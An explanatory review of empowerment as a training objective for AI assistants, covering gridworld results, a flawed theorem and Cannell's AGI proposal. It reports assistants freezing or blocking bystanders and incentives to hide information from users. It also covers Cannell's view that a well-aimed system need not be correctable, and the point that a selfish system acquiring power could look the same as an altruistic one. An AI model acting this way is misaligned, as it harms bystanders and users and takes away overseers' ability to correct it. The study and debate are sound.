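The environments are grids of five by five squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and when they reach it, the goal moves to another square. The generator boxes the user in at the start, so that there is something for the assistant to do, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's path. Researchers trained assistants with different abilities on 100 random layouts each. One objective was the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help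 the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

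For the assistants that had to stand next to a box, the difference between the objectives was not statistically significant. For the other two assistants, the difference was significant, and training on empowerment harmed bystanders less. The paper suggests that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may remove the incentive to do this. The experiments did not test this explanation separately.

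The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood inside it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did not help the user. This counts as a loss because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander. It might not count as a loss compared with an assistant that does nothing.

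The percentages also depend on a rough estimate of empowerment. The paper defines empowerment for the policies that everyone follows, but its program tries each of a person's possible actions equally often, moves everybody at random until the three-step horizon, and records the square where the person ends up. This estimate reflects how the assistant has arranged the boxes, but not what it will do next. An assistant standing permanently on a bystander's goal is treated as if it were about to move away. The rates also count any loss above zero, so they measure how often bystanders lose empowerment but not how much they lose.

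### When the losses add up

The paper's theorem concerns local trade-offs, which are assistant actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment by at least δᵤ and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with the reference assistant. Let m be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses such actions, and let ε be the most that the bystander gains from everything else it does. The theorem states that the bystander loses overall if

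m × δ_B > ε

In the special case where the assistant controls a bottleneck, it may face a local trade-off between the user and a bystander. For example, closing a doorway with a box might help the user but reduce the places the bystander can reach.

The idea is sensible, but the proof counts some losses more than once. Suppose a trained assistant keeps a door shut that the reference assistant would open immediately, and the bystander loses 1 bit at every step as a result. With γ = 0.9, the long-run loss is 10 bits, and δ_B already includes all 10. But the trained assistant makes the choice again at every step, so m is also 10, and the formula gives a loss of 100 bits.

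This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose only half the episodes have such a door, and in the other half the assistant gives the bystander an extra 2 bits per step, or 20 in the long run. Then m × δ_B is 50 and ε is at most 20, so the condition holds. But on average the bystander loses 5 bits from the doors and gains 10 from the other episodes. The theorem needs to count only the additional loss each action causes.

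As a remedy, the paper tests training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Training on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

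Summing everyone's empowerment with equal weights is a choice about whose interests count, and the sum becomes harder to defend as more people share the space. With nine bystanders, a gain of 0.25 bits for each outweighs a loss of 2 bits for the user who asked for help. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic for strangers.

### What a maximising assistant has reason to do

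The coding assistant imitates text someone has already written, so its training does not reward it for finding new ways to raise the score. An assistant that learns by trial and error can find them, including ones that work against the user.

An assistant trained to raise a person's empowerment can keep their options open when they want to commit, such as when a family decides to have a child. Stephen Zhao gives the further examples of tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who tie themselves to a tree, who also limit their own options by choice. He also cites the *Lunar Lander* copilot, which hovered and kept the player from landing, and concludes that human empowerment is not a safe target to maximise.

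A common reply is that the copilot looked only a short way ahead. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing would preserve more options than hovering. Zhao answers that no horizon is obviously right. A short one makes the assistant short-sighted, while a long one makes it keep the person from ever spending their money. He considers an assistant that switches to goal inference when it detects that someone wants to commit, but doubts that this would work well. It would also bring back the guesswork about goals that empowerment was meant to avoid.

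At longer horizons, effective empowerment can favour the switch that locks. An assistant trained to raise it can therefore commit a person who wants to stay free, as well as hold back someone who wants to commit.

Another incentive is to limit what the person can observe. Suppose someone wants a tool that is in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and a sign shows which. The state includes the tool's location. If the person can read the sign, they always go to the correct room, so their move is predictable from the state and has no effective empowerment. If the assistant covers the sign, they have to guess:

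| Sign | Effective empowerment (bits) | Capacity empowerment (bits) | Finds the tool at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Covered | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would cover the sign. Maximising capacity instead removes this incentive, since both rooms are available either way. But if the outcome is what the person's senses register, a mirror that reflects every gesture or a program that repeats every typed word provides a great deal of capacity without giving the person any influence over the rest of the world. Measuring the state of the world instead of the person's sensations reduces this problem.

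The designer also decides whom to empower. The same training method works whether the assistant is meant to empower a patient, a hospital or a government, and reversing the sign of the reward produces an assistant that reduces someone's influence.

### Empowering others as an alignment target

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has made the most ambitious case for the objective. He proposes it for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work. The usual difficulty in alignment, or making such a system pursue what people want, is that human values are complicated and change over time. Cannell argues that the system can mostly do without a detailed model of those values.

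Cannell's main premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence usually help people get whatever they ultimately want. The further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble each other, because nearly all of those plans begin by gaining power to act later. A system that raises people's empowerment would therefore help them towards their long-term goals, even if it had never learned what those goals were. It would remain useful under almost any values, so it would avoid the growing errors that a model of human values would make as those values changed. Cannell sketches this convergence in a formula for people who discount the future very little, but does not prove it.

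He then argues that a powerful system would need almost nothing extra to have this capability. It needs an approximation of empowerment to pursue its own aims, and models of itself and other people to predict the world. If so, the difference between a selfish system and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises. A critic replied that the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, and found no compelling argument to rule this out. Even if the conclusion is true, the system still has to identify the right people in its model of the world and keep track of them as they change.

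Cannell accepts that the empowerment objective leaves out short-term pleasures. A person who spends $100 on a good meal gives up future options, so a system that optimized only for empowerment would advise against it. Cannell suggests learning people's values for the near future, where he thinks they are easier to model, and using empowerment for the distant future.

One critic imagines a box that encrypts a person's movements and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would then carry a huge amount of information about the future, but the future would have nothing to do with what they wanted. This is the scrambled interface on a larger scale, and a longer horizon does not solve it. The critic also points out that people may want less power, for example because they don't trust themselves with it, want others to have some, or don't want to be able to destroy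 the sun with a typing error.

Other critics worry that the system could manipulate people into wanting power above everything else instead of giving them resources, since a measure of their later influence might favour either. Cannell replies that a system more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them than to change them, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity for their empowerment to mean anything. But the first argument offers no protection where manipulating people is easier than creating wealth for them, and the second depends on a definition of identity that nobody has supplied.

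The dispute is sharpest over a person who wants to die. Cannell expects a system that maximised empowerment to prevent the death, and he counts this in its favour because he thinks most such wishes come from suffering that a capable system could relieve. His critics answer that some people make the choice after careful thought, and that several countries allow assisted dying. They also object that a person should not have to negotiate with a machine to give up power. Cannell thinks a system with the right objective does not need to be correctable, but these critics argue that if people need to overrule the system, its objective is wrong.

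People also make mistakes, and more power can make the mistakes worse. Cannell replies that restrictions can be empowering in the long run. A fence at the top of a staircase prevents a disabling fall, and someone who gives up access to an addictive drug keeps more control over their life. This reply works only if the measure reflects how people actually behave. Channel capacity assumes a person who can choose the best action every time, and a perfectly rational person would never need the fence.

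Cannell gives a related example against capacity. Some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who typed it, so a naive calculation would count that money as available to everybody. He concludes that a practical measure must count only what a person could realistically work out and do. That brings his proposal closer to effective empowerment, so it also depends on people's habits and what they happen to know.

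Cannell's evidence is mostly small simulations. In one, an assistant opened a door for another agent and then moved out of its way without knowing its goal. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the agent's path to stop it from entering a tunnel where it would have few options. Cannell also concedes that a much more capable system would be hard to test, because power is useful for almost any purpose. An altruistic system and a selfish one would both start by acquiring it, and people might be unable to tell the two apart from what they say or do.
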